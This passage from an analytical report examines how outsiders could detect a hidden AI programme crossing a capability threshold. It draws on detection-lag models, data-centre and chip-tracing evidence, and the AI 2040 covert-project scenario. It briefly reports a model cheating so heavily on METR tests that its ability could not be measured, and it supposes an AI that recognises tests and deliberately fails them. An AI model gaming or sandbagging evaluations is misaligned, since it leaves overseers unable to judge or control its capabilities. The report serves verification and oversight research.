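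Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares 11.3 hours with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours with nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A threshold of 40 hours, for example, would have fallen between the two figures, so whether Sol had crossed it would have depended on which scoring rule METR chose. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

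METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both were sensible sources, but an inspector could not use either with much confidence to assess a hidden programme, because the developer would not share its scores and the trend would not predict a sudden breakthrough. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

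### How late a test is likely to be

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turned the idea of a lower bound into a mathematical model of how far tests lag behind a model's real ability. They place all dangers on a single scale, on which *y* is the true level that the AI has reached. Nobody can observe *y* directly. Evaluators run tests for different levels, and their estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which a test detects the danger:

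*ŷ* = the highest level with a positive test

Tests vary in quality, which Bova and colleagues represent by a sensitivity, *r*. Roughly speaking, *r* is the rate at which tests detect danger per unit of the scale. If *r* is high near level 5, evaluators are likely to notice an AI that has reached that level. If *r* is zero, they have no working test there. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level *x* is:

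*F*(*x*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between *x* and the true level. The estimate can stay at or below *x* only if all of those tests miss. The exponential turns the total into a probability, which is 1 when there is no testing in that range and falls towards zero as testing improves. If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the formula becomes *F*(*x*) = exp(−*k*(*y* − *x*)).

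The bias of the estimate is the average estimate minus the true level:

bias = *E*[*ŷ*] − *y* = −(1 − exp(−*ky*)) / *k*

The expression on the right applies when sensitivity is constant and the scale starts at zero. The bias is negative because the model includes missed dangers but no false alarms, so the tests can only underestimate. Bova and colleagues call the bias positive at one point, but their formula gives a negative number. For a highly capable AI, the shortfall approaches 1/*k*, so doubling the sensitivity halves the shortfall.

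Let *T* be the threshold. Once the AI has passed it, the probability that evaluators have detected the crossing is:

*P* = 1 − *F*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−*k*(*y* − *T*))

The probability of detecting a crossing from outside is zero at the threshold and rises as the AI moves further beyond it, because more tests then have a chance to detect the danger.

The expected lag is the average time between the crossing and its detection. Bova and colleagues calculate it only for crossings that evaluators eventually detect. They multiply each possible delay by the probability density of a first detection at that moment, add up the results, and divide by the overall probability of detection. Suppose that danger rises by one level per time step and stops at a maximum *n* steps after the crossing. With constant sensitivity, the probability of missing the crossing altogether is *Q* = exp(−*kn*), and the expected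 lag is:

expected lag = 1/*k* − *nQ* / (1 − *Q*)

The first term is the average wait if testing could go on indefinitely. The second term reduces that average to exclude cases in which detection would have come after the maximum.

This example uses a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. The table compares good tests (*k* = 2) with weak ones (*k* = 0.5). It also shows the results if sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests. The results match Bova and colleagues' examples, allowing for rounding.

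| | Good tests | Weak tests | Good tests up to level 6 | Weak tests up to level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate when the true level is 6 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Chance of detecting the crossing by level 6 | 86% | 39% | 86% | 39% |
| Chance of still missing it at level 10 | Under 0.01% | 8% | 9% | 41% |
| Expected lag if detected, in time steps | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.47 | 1.27 |

With weak tests, an AI at level 6 looks on average like an AI at level 4.1, so officials would probably think they still had time after the AI had already crossed the threshold. In the last row, the expected lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27 without the harder tests, but only because the average excludes the 41% of crossings that evaluators now miss, so the drop is not an improvement.

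An average lag is not enough to plan a response either. In the earlier hypothetical case on warning time, the authority had to detect the crossing within 125 days. If one time step is 60 days, weak tests have an expected lag of 93 days, which is within that limit, but they still have about a 35% chance of taking longer than 125 days. With good tests, that chance is under 2%.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a testing budget between the level that AI seems to have reached and the more severe levels above it. Testing only the current level leaves evaluators unprepared for a jump in capability, while testing only for the threshold means that nobody sees AI approaching it and governments may not have prepared a response. The paper's model also suggests that competition is dangerous for testing, because companies in a hurry spend less on new tests. The old tests work well for a while and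 then fail together as AI systems move beyond them.

The model is better for comparing testing strategies than for predicting dates. Bova and colleagues admit that they cannot yet work out real sensitivities from published evaluations, and that real tests do produce false positives. METR's trouble with Sol is an example, since an evaluator who counted cheating as success might report an ability the AI system did not have. Bova and colleagues' formulas also treat tests as separate chances to detect a danger, but an AI system that recognised tests and deliberately failed them might defeat them all, however many there were.

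Whether outsiders can detect that a covert programme has crossed a threshold depends mainly on their access to the model. Evaluators without access can't test it, so testing has no chance of detecting the crossing, however far past the threshold the programme goes. They would have to rely on other evidence.

### What a hidden model might give away

Investigators could look for chips and buildings, but these would show only that a programme exists. Evidence about what its models can do has to come from the models' effects or from people who have seen the models.

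A company might hide its best model and still use it to improve the ones it declares. Inspectors could test the declared models for gains that the company's reported research does not explain. Scher warns that this cannot work when development is entirely secret, because inspectors need a model to test. Researchers are also bad at predicting how much a given amount of data, computation and algorithmic work should improve a model, so inspectors would struggle to tell which gains are unexplained. The company may have cleaned its data or applied a published idea unusually well. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate further, which seems right.

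Training code may be more revealing. A hidden group could develop a method on a small secret cluster and then need a large, declared one to use it at scale. Scher suggests that inspectors review training runs on declared clusters for undisclosed methods. But two teams can have the same idea independently, and a covert programme with enough chips of its own would never submit its code.

Unusually skilled cyber operations are another possible sign. An attack that combined many unknown software flaws, or hit hundreds of targets at once with a different method for each, might be beyond known human teams. But a government may have spent years collecting those flaws, or criminals may have bought them. The attacker might also be using somebody else's model, perhaps a stolen one. Even when AI is responsible, the victim may not know whose it is. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack four days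 before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The link might have taken much longer to establish if the developer had wanted to stay hidden.

Published research is a good way to identify people who want recognition or who reject a ban on principle. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. An unexpected series of strong results might mean that a laboratory is using an undeclared AI system to do research, but it might also mean that the laboratory hired well or published several years of work at once. A lack of publications is even harder to interpret. Well-known scientists may stop publishing because they have joined a secret programme, but many companies also keep ordinary commercial research private.

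Insiders could provide the most direct evidence, because they may know what the model did in a test. Scher proposes secure channels, financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He points to an American programme for reporting financial misconduct that pays 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. The effectiveness of interviews is also uncertain if interviewees can lie without being detected.

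An informant can also be sincere but wrong. An employee may have seen one impressive demonstration without knowing how often the model failed, or may have mistaken a target for a result. Others may exaggerate out of anger or for a reward. An authority should ask for evidence it can check, such as test logs, and look for a second witness who did not hear the story from the first.

People also have to feel able to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would make it harder for an authority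 to learn of a concealed test result.

Several weak signs together may be stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 of the organisations under watch has a hidden model past the threshold, and that a certain sign appears in 60% of those organisations and 5% of the others. An organisation that shows the sign then has about an 11% chance of hiding such a model. If it also shows a second, independent sign of equal strength, the chance rises to about 59%. That figure is too high if both signs could have the same innocent cause. For instance, a newly published algorithm could explain both a jump in a company's declared models and a burst of impressive research.

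### The observability problem

Countries that do not trust inspectors may plan to watch each other and act alone. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The threat depends on each state knowing roughly how far the other has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, gives four reasons to doubt that they would know:

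- Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The commentary cites DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- Progress may come in rapid bursts, which leaves intelligence agencies little time to notice and interpret it.
- Development may take place in many laboratories and at many sites, all of which an agency would have to watch.
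- Spying can raise tensions by itself, since an agent who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it. The rival may respond with greater secrecy or false information.

False alarms and missed advances could both be disastrous. In one of the commentary's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, and prepares to sabotage it. In another, American agencies miss a powerful new model architecture and do nothing.

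Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated part of this objection. Their paper, as quoted in the commentary, asks states to learn to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", and includes scientists' professional activities among the things to watch. They rely on cyber espionage being relatively easy, and expect AI-assisted verification to help in the distant future, when development may need less centralisation or computing power. The commentary replies that those tools do not yet exist and may arrive too late.

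The appeal to espionage is the best part of the answer. A spy who copies a laboratory's internal test results gets some of what an embedded evaluator sees, without the redactions. But METR had the company's cooperation, extensive internal data and interviews with staff, and could still say only that a crossing was plausible. A spy would usually have fewer documents and no chance to ask what they meant, and would have to consider whether the rival had planted them. Espionage may well identify an enormous project that aims openly at superintelligence, but it is much less likely to establish when one model inside that project passed a particular threshold.

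### What would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about how often each kind of observer would notice a crossing, and researchers could measure that. A cooperating company could give the same series of models to an embedded team, a pre-release tester and a group with access only to the public product, then record when each observer reported a given ability. Comparing the dates would give real detection lags to replace the invented ones.

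Tests also need to be tried against deliberate concealment. Developers could train models to hide a known, harmless skill and ask evaluators to find it. They could include models with no hidden skill to count false alarms. The evaluators would have to find the skill in 29 out of 29 models that hide one to show, with 95% confidence, that they detect at least 90% of such skills. Failure in a few cases would be enough to rule out any treaty that relied on those tests alone.

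Evidence about hidden programmes is harder to get, but a government could test its own ability to find them. One agency could run a small secret AI project while another, without being told where or whether the project existed, tried to find it and estimate what its models could do. The second agency would also need to investigate several organisations with no secret project, so that the test measured how often it raised false alarms. A government could also compare its old intelligence estimates of foreign models with what those models turned out to do, starting with what its analysts believed about DeepSeek in the months before R1.

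## Whether a hidden programme could reach a threshold

Even if outsiders cannot test a hidden model, they can compare the computing power its owner could hide with the computing power a dangerous model needs. Satellite images, electricity records and chip sales put rough limits on how much a programme could hide. The amount needed varies enormously between thresholds, and it can fall suddenly when somebody publishes a better algorithm or releases a stronger model.

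Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of a treaty's inspectors into three tasks: stopping declared facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go only to declared facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. They expect the last task to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, because small clusters are much harder to find. The first two tasks stay manageable even when the clusters that matter are small, because inspectors inside a facility can cut its power as a last resort and only a few factories in the world can make advanced chips.

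### What a building gives away

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility of that size has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and with 100 it looks like ordinary air conditioning.

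Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. An estimate cited in the paper puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is few enough to check one by one. However, the estimate probably misses some Chinese sites, and smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and a load that small is also normal for many shops and cold stores. An overseer needs the electricity company's help to see these records, but can use satellites without anyone's permission.

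The table compares these limits with the training each cluster could do in a year, using the earlier assumptions for an H100 at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Computation in a year | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Nothing distinctive to see from outside |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | Hard to tell from ordinary commercial buildings |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Mostly detectable, unless the owner hides it |
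| 100,000 | 100 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | Difficult to hide, but a hidden site remains possible |

Detection starts to weaken for clusters of about 10,000 chips, and a cluster of that size could exceed the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations within a year.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program (a classifier) to identify data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that level. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the study tested no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A classifier that detects half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

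Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at 10 MW but cannot establish the smallest facility that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research, but they may also do worse in a real search, where almost none of the buildings they look at are covert facilities. If a country had 200,000 buildings of a suitable size and a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 2,000 false leads before they could be confident about one hidden site.

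Concealment weakens the evidence further. According to the paper, unconcealed facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but concealed facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 cannot be ruled out. The upper figure is a judgement that is not based on an experiment, and the paper calls for much more research on this part of the problem.

Employees may also reveal a hidden programme, and larger sites need more of them. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of telling the authority within a year, the chance of exposure that year would be 87% for a site with 200 employees and 18% for one with 20. These numbers are invented, and employees are not really independent, since a state can choose people it expects to stay loyal. But the calculation suggests why a programme ten times larger is harder to keep secret, even if no satellite sees it.

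### Chips with no known owner

An authority can also use the supply of chips to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributes about 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million, which they take as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

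A million H100s in one place would draw about 1,000 MW, a hundred times the level at which Clymer's classifier became reliable. The search for buildings therefore limits a single site more tightly than the chip count does. Newer chips do more computing per watt, though, so the same computing power will fit into a smaller building each year.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch finds American data centres from satellite images, building permits and other local documents. Epoch's wider catalogue covers facilities that house only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, partly because Epoch was looking for large sites that it could verify from public sources. A treaty would locate more of the chips by requiring owners to declare the rest, but inspectors would still have to compare each declaration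 with a physical count.

The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China gives some idea of how many can be smuggled past export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's computing power.

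Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000, so they broadly agree.

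The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives a range of 10–80% in the text and 10–60% in a footnote. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 3 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only 375,000 at 80%. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in the trade records it examined, and said this almost certainly understated the true volume. By comparison, a single American indictment cited by Epoch alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of chips.

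However, smuggling chips is different from running a covert programme. The buyers hid the chips from American export officials, and Chinese law does not prohibit their sale. The reporting that Epoch cites describes dozens of sellers, with orders ranging from a few chips to a couple of thousand, so we can infer little from the total about the largest cluster anybody has assembled from them. The total does show that hundreds of thousands of chips can leave the official supply chain while a major government is trying to stop them.

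### The covert project in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, worked through what a state might do with such chips. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the deal, each country declares its chips, lets the other monitor its data centres, and publishes its AI research.

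In one branch of the scenario, China cheats by running a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses around half of them for AI research, so the covert project has about a two-hundredth of the computing power that open developers devote to research. To win, it must both stay undetected and progress fast enough, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10%.

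The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, made the same argument in an interview. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

The size of the hidden project is the first assumption to test. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had unambiguous evidence. If the world's stock were 200 million H100-equivalents, that would be between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The supplement's median estimate, before allowing for detection, was about 1.5 million, three times the scenario's figure. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of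 the scenario, uses a hidden share of 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), or 3 million H100-equivalents on the same stock.

All of these shares are lower than the 3% that Epoch estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. If 3% of the 2029 stock went missing, the hidden project could have 6 million H100-equivalents. There is reason to expect better enforcement under the deal, because both governments would track new chips from the factory and China would have to account for the ones it already had. But those controls do not exist yet, and the scenario's estimate depends on competent American officials putting them in place.

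The second assumption is that less computing power means much slower progress. Suppose open developers use *K* times as much computing power for research as the hidden project does. If research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the exponent *a*, the hidden project would need *K*^*a* years to make the progress that open developers make in one. The table shows the result for three values of *a*, assuming that open developers use 100 million H100-equivalents.

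| Hidden project | *K* | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 200 years | 14 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 67 years | 8.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 million | 33 | 33 years | 5.8 years | 2.9 years |

Alexander says that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That fits the left-hand side of the table, but on the right the delay is only a few years. Nobody has measured *a* for frontier research, and the formula leaves out what the project could learn from others. The deal requires open developers to publish their methods, so the hidden project would get many improvements without having to discover them itself. To limit this, the plan tries to make progress come mainly from adding chips, because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

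Chips also wear out. A reader of *AI 2040* objected that most would fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that could not replace them. If half failed every five years, 500,000 chips would shrink to 125,000 after ten. But algorithms would make up for the loss if they improved by just 15% a year, and the most cautious estimates mentioned earlier are far above that. Wear would therefore give the authority significantly more time only if restrictions on research also worked.

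Another reader objected that researchers would probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, so the plan's controls on giant clusters would achieve little. Alexander concedes in Astral Codex Ten that once people can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work. They disagree about how soon that will happen, and the chip figures cannot show who is right.

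Another reader, replying to the AI Futures Project, disputed the claim that China would have no reason to try a covert project. The reader argued that slowing the United States might be worthwhile in itself, so China could sign the deal and run a covert project even if it was unlikely to win. This is a good argument about motive, but it leaves out what China would lose if the United States discovered the project and the deal collapsed. It also doesn't change the project's estimated chance of success.

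The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China will be as far behind as the scenario assumes. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and leaves open whether the lead will grow. A smaller lead would mean that a hidden Chinese project started closer to the frontier. The scenario team calls its uncertainty about covert projects substantial, and says its members had different intuitions while they were writing. The team's confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040 also depends partly on better lie detectors and verification tools that do not yet exist.

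The figure of less than 10% is the chance that a covert project overtakes a world with hundreds of times more computing power. Crossing a capability threshold is much easier because the threshold is fixed. On the earlier assumptions, 500,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP of training in about six days. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which would take the same 500,000 chips 32 years. A project with no prospect of catching the leaders could therefore still build a model that passed a threshold for cyber attack or biological weapons, and a monitoring regime would need to know about it.

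### Starting from other people's work

These comparisons assume that a hidden programme does its own research and trains its own models, but it may have to do much less. Scher, citing Barnett, reports that about half the innovations behind two leading models could have been developed with eight H100s, far fewer than the physical methods above could find.

That estimate counts innovations without weighing how much each one helped. One reader of *AI 2040*, who mostly agreed with it, estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. Both figures could be right. Suppose that researchers found five ideas on small clusters, each of which cut the computation needed for training by 5%, and five on large clusters, each of which halved it. Half the ideas would have come from small clusters, but together those would cut the computation by only about 23%, while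 the ideas from large clusters would cut it by about 97%. Working out how much each innovation in Barnett's list contributed to the final models would be a useful test.

A small group with a very good idea would struggle to reach a high threshold alone, unless it started from an existing model. But it could greatly help a state project that had the chips, or publish the idea and help everyone.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide such a start. They trail the best closed models by about four months. If that gap held for cyber ability, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear around the beginning of 2027, and a hidden group would only have to download it. The gap in cyber ability may well be longer, and the comparison leaves out companies' unreleased models. But even a one-year gap would be short compared with the decade that *AI 2040* gives its covert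 project.

The group might then improve the model with little compute. In 12 days, 100 H100s could do the 4 × 10^22 FLOP of fine-tuning estimated earlier for DeepSeek-R1. So little training would probably not take a mediocre model past a critical threshold, but it might be enough for a model that was already close.

The critical essay on *AI 2040* notes that the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models. Covert programmes could still use models released before the ban, so a deal signed a year later would leave them with a year's worth of better models to start from.

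A covert programme could avoid the delay by stealing the weights of a model already past a threshold, which would give it the victim's abilities the same day. In the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten, data centres have such slow connections to the outside world that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. That protection might force a covert project to rely on its own chips. Without it, the size of the project's cluster would matter less than the security of the best laboratory it could steal from.

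A hidden programme's chance of reaching a threshold depends heavily on whether anyone else has reached it first. If a model that has reached the threshold is freely available, almost any group can get it. If only a few companies have such a model, the programme must either steal it or train its own on a large cluster, which is difficult to hide, though a state may be able to. Reaching a threshold before anyone else is hardest, because the programme can't copy anyone and has far fewer chips than competitors that operate openly.

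### A secret in a declared building

None of these physical signals would reveal that a known company had concealed a single test result, because a test that finds a dangerous ability looks the same from outside as one that finds nothing. Satellites can photograph the company's data centres, its electricity supplier knows the load, and its chips are probably among the 15.7 million that Epoch has traced. This evidence only confirms what was already known, that the company has enough computing power to cross a threshold.

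A secret state project has to obtain the chips, house them and catch up, and it can fail at any of these steps, whereas the company only has to keep a few people from talking. Even if an authority spent its whole budget looking for hidden buildings, it would be no more likely to learn about the company's result.

This case falls under the first task that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, which is preventing violations in facilities that inspectors already know about. The measures they list include on-site inspectors, devices that measure a cluster's power use and network traffic, and repeating some of the company's declared computations to check that it described them truthfully. These might reveal an undeclared training run. But to uncover a concealed test result, inspectors would have to rerun the test on the same model, which requires access to the weights and a reason to suspect that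 model.

The paper treats this first task as technically solvable because, in the worst case, inspectors could shut a facility down. That would be a reasonable response to an unauthorised training run they had detected. It would help little if the company had done nothing visibly wrong, because no authority could keep shutting down data centres on the chance that one of them held an unreported result.

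### Better numbers

Inexpensive studies could reduce some of the uncertainty about hidden clusters. Researchers could repeat Clymer's study with a larger sample, especially of data centres between 3 and 10 MW, and add ordinary buildings with similar cooling equipment to measure false alarms. Intelligence agencies could run the same test with their own images and publish at least the size at which they start to miss sites. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power unilaterally, which would be valuable even without a treaty.

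An audit could replace some of the guesswork about missing chips. Suppose governments drew 300 serial numbers at random from manufacturers' records and asked the registered owners to produce the chips. If 1% of all chips were missing, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if every chip turned up, governments could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% were missing. Testing for a share as small as the 0.25% in the *AI 2040* scenario with the same confidence would take about 1,200 chips. One missing chip would not prove there was a covert programme, because it might have broken or been sold for parts.

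Serial numbers could also improve the smuggling estimate. Suppose investigators have a list of 300,000 smuggled chips from court cases, then independently find 50,000 on the Chinese market. If 12,500 of those were already on the list, the list would contain about a quarter of all smuggled chips, and the total would be about 1.2 million. Epoch AI cannot do this now because it does not know how many chips its two sets of evidence have in common.

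The effect of computing power on research speed is harder to measure and probably matters more. A large AI company could give several teams of similar ability the same research problem and different numbers of chips, then compare their progress over some months. It would have to keep the teams from sharing results and repeat the experiment on several kinds of problem. The results would give a first estimate of *a*, and so a rough idea of whether a project with 1.5 million hidden chips would need 67 years to match one year of open research, or three and a half.

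## What a late response costs

A hidden model that crosses a capability threshold seldom causes its worst harm on the same day. Its owner first has to put it to use or train it further, and an authority that learns of the crossing in the meantime can still act. Under the timing condition given earlier, detection lag, decision time and response time must together fit within *H*, the interval from the crossing to irreversible harm (*L* + *D* + *R* ≤ *H*).

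*H* depends on the harm. A thief can copy a model in hours, while a group building a biological weapon still needs materials and a laboratory. An authority therefore has several deadlines and doesn't know any of them exactly. Suppose *H* is equally likely to be any length between 60 and 360 days, and the authority needs 120 days from the crossing to respond effectively. It then has a 20% chance of being too late. Saving 30 days, whether in detecting, deciding or acting, would halve that risk.

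### What gets worse in the meantime

Delay does damage in four ways. The most obvious is that the model improves. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An authority that learned at the end of October about a test result from early July would have been preparing for a model when three newer ones had already been trained.

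Copies of the weights also spread. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Each further copy makes investigators less likely to recover them all. If they had a 95% chance of recovering any one copy, and the chances were independent, they would have only a 36% chance of recovering all of 20 copies.

A late response also gives the hidden owner time to gain leverage. A state that has spent six months with a model that finds software flaws may have collected hundreds of them and broken into its rivals' networks, making it more dangerous to confront than at the start. Governments seem to adopt such models quickly. In June 2026, Transformer relayed reports that the US National Security Agency was already using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations. A company gains milder leverage, because its customers come to depend on the model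 and will object if an authority withdraws it.

A late response also gives defenders less time to prepare. Suppose an attacker needs 100 days to get ready and software makers need 60 days to write and install the fixes. If they hear of the danger on day 30, they finish with ten days to spare, but if they hear on day 60, they are exposed for 20 days. Some defences take much longer. Transformer reported that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a letter in June 2026 urging Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Congress would have to pass such a law, and suppliers would then have to build the screening.

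A late response matters more when nobody can undo the harm. An authority can stop a training run and the developer can delete the model, although the deletion is hard to prove. A company can withdraw a model from its customers. After a cyber attack, the victims can usually replace their passwords, repair the flaw and restore their systems from backups, with some time and expense, but they cannot make stolen data secret again. It is practically impossible to recall a model that anyone can download or a training method that enough people know. Deaths are irreversible, and a pathogen that has begun to spread may be impossible to contain.

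If an authority seizes the chips, the hidden owner can't extend its lead, but it may still have a better model than anyone else, along with whatever its researchers learned. An authority that can't do everything quickly should therefore probably secure the weights and stop further training before it investigates who broke which rule.

### A month, three months, a year

METR's 50% time horizon is the usual measure of how fast models improve. If it doubles every *T* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by:

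2^(*t*/*T*)

Estimates of the doubling time *T* differ. METR first put it at seven months, or growth of about 3.3 times a year, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. METR's January 2026 update gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts the new pace at tenfold a year, equivalent to doubling about every 110 days. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic were close to four months.

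| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| A year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a model that can handle eight-hour tasks when it crosses a threshold would be followed by one that can handle tasks of nine and a half hours after 30 days, and 64 hours after a year. A month's delay looks tolerable on every estimate of the growth rate. After a year, the projected task lengths differ by a factor of five, and even the slowest growth would produce a very different model.

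A model that can complete tasks twice as long is not twice as dangerous, and a model may gain a particular dangerous ability at any point along the curve. Progress also comes in steps, when a new model is ready. If a leading laboratory released models at even intervals of 49 days, the median gap, a 30-day delay would include a new release about 60% of the time. *METR Time Horizons* expected the pace of progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. Until then, developers could quickly increase the computing they spent on it because they were starting from so little.

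All these doubling times come from companies with enormous and growing stocks of chips. A hidden programme with few chips would move more slowly, mainly because it could run fewer experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A programme that saved all its chips for one big run would have almost none left for the experiments needed to do that run well.

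Small programmes may also get less from each new idea. By another estimate in the same paper, better algorithms for the main stage of training cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of frontier models, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over two years, those rates compound to factors of 6.3 and 2.3. The world's stock of chips is also growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, so a hidden cluster that started with 1% of the total and could not add chips would have less than 0.1% two years later.

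The earlier formula for research speed gives a rough idea of the effect. With 1.5 million hidden chips against 100 million in the open, the hidden project would take 14 months to match four months of open progress if the exponent *a* were 0.3, and 33 months if it were 0.5. Its models' time horizon would then grow by 6–16% in 90 days, instead of 70%. This extra time disappears if the project can copy others' published work or steal their unpublished work.

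### After automated research

People still direct AI research. Experts disagree about what will happen to its pace when AI systems do most of the work, and the answer could change *H* more than anything else in the inequality.

*AI 2040* gives the shortest estimate. In its default trajectory, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top human experts. The AI Futures Project recommends against publishing frontier weights partly because a covert project could use them to attempt the same jump. But the two-month estimate is for developers with most of the world's chips. A project with a two-hundredth of their computing power would take 10 to 28 months under the same two exponents as before.

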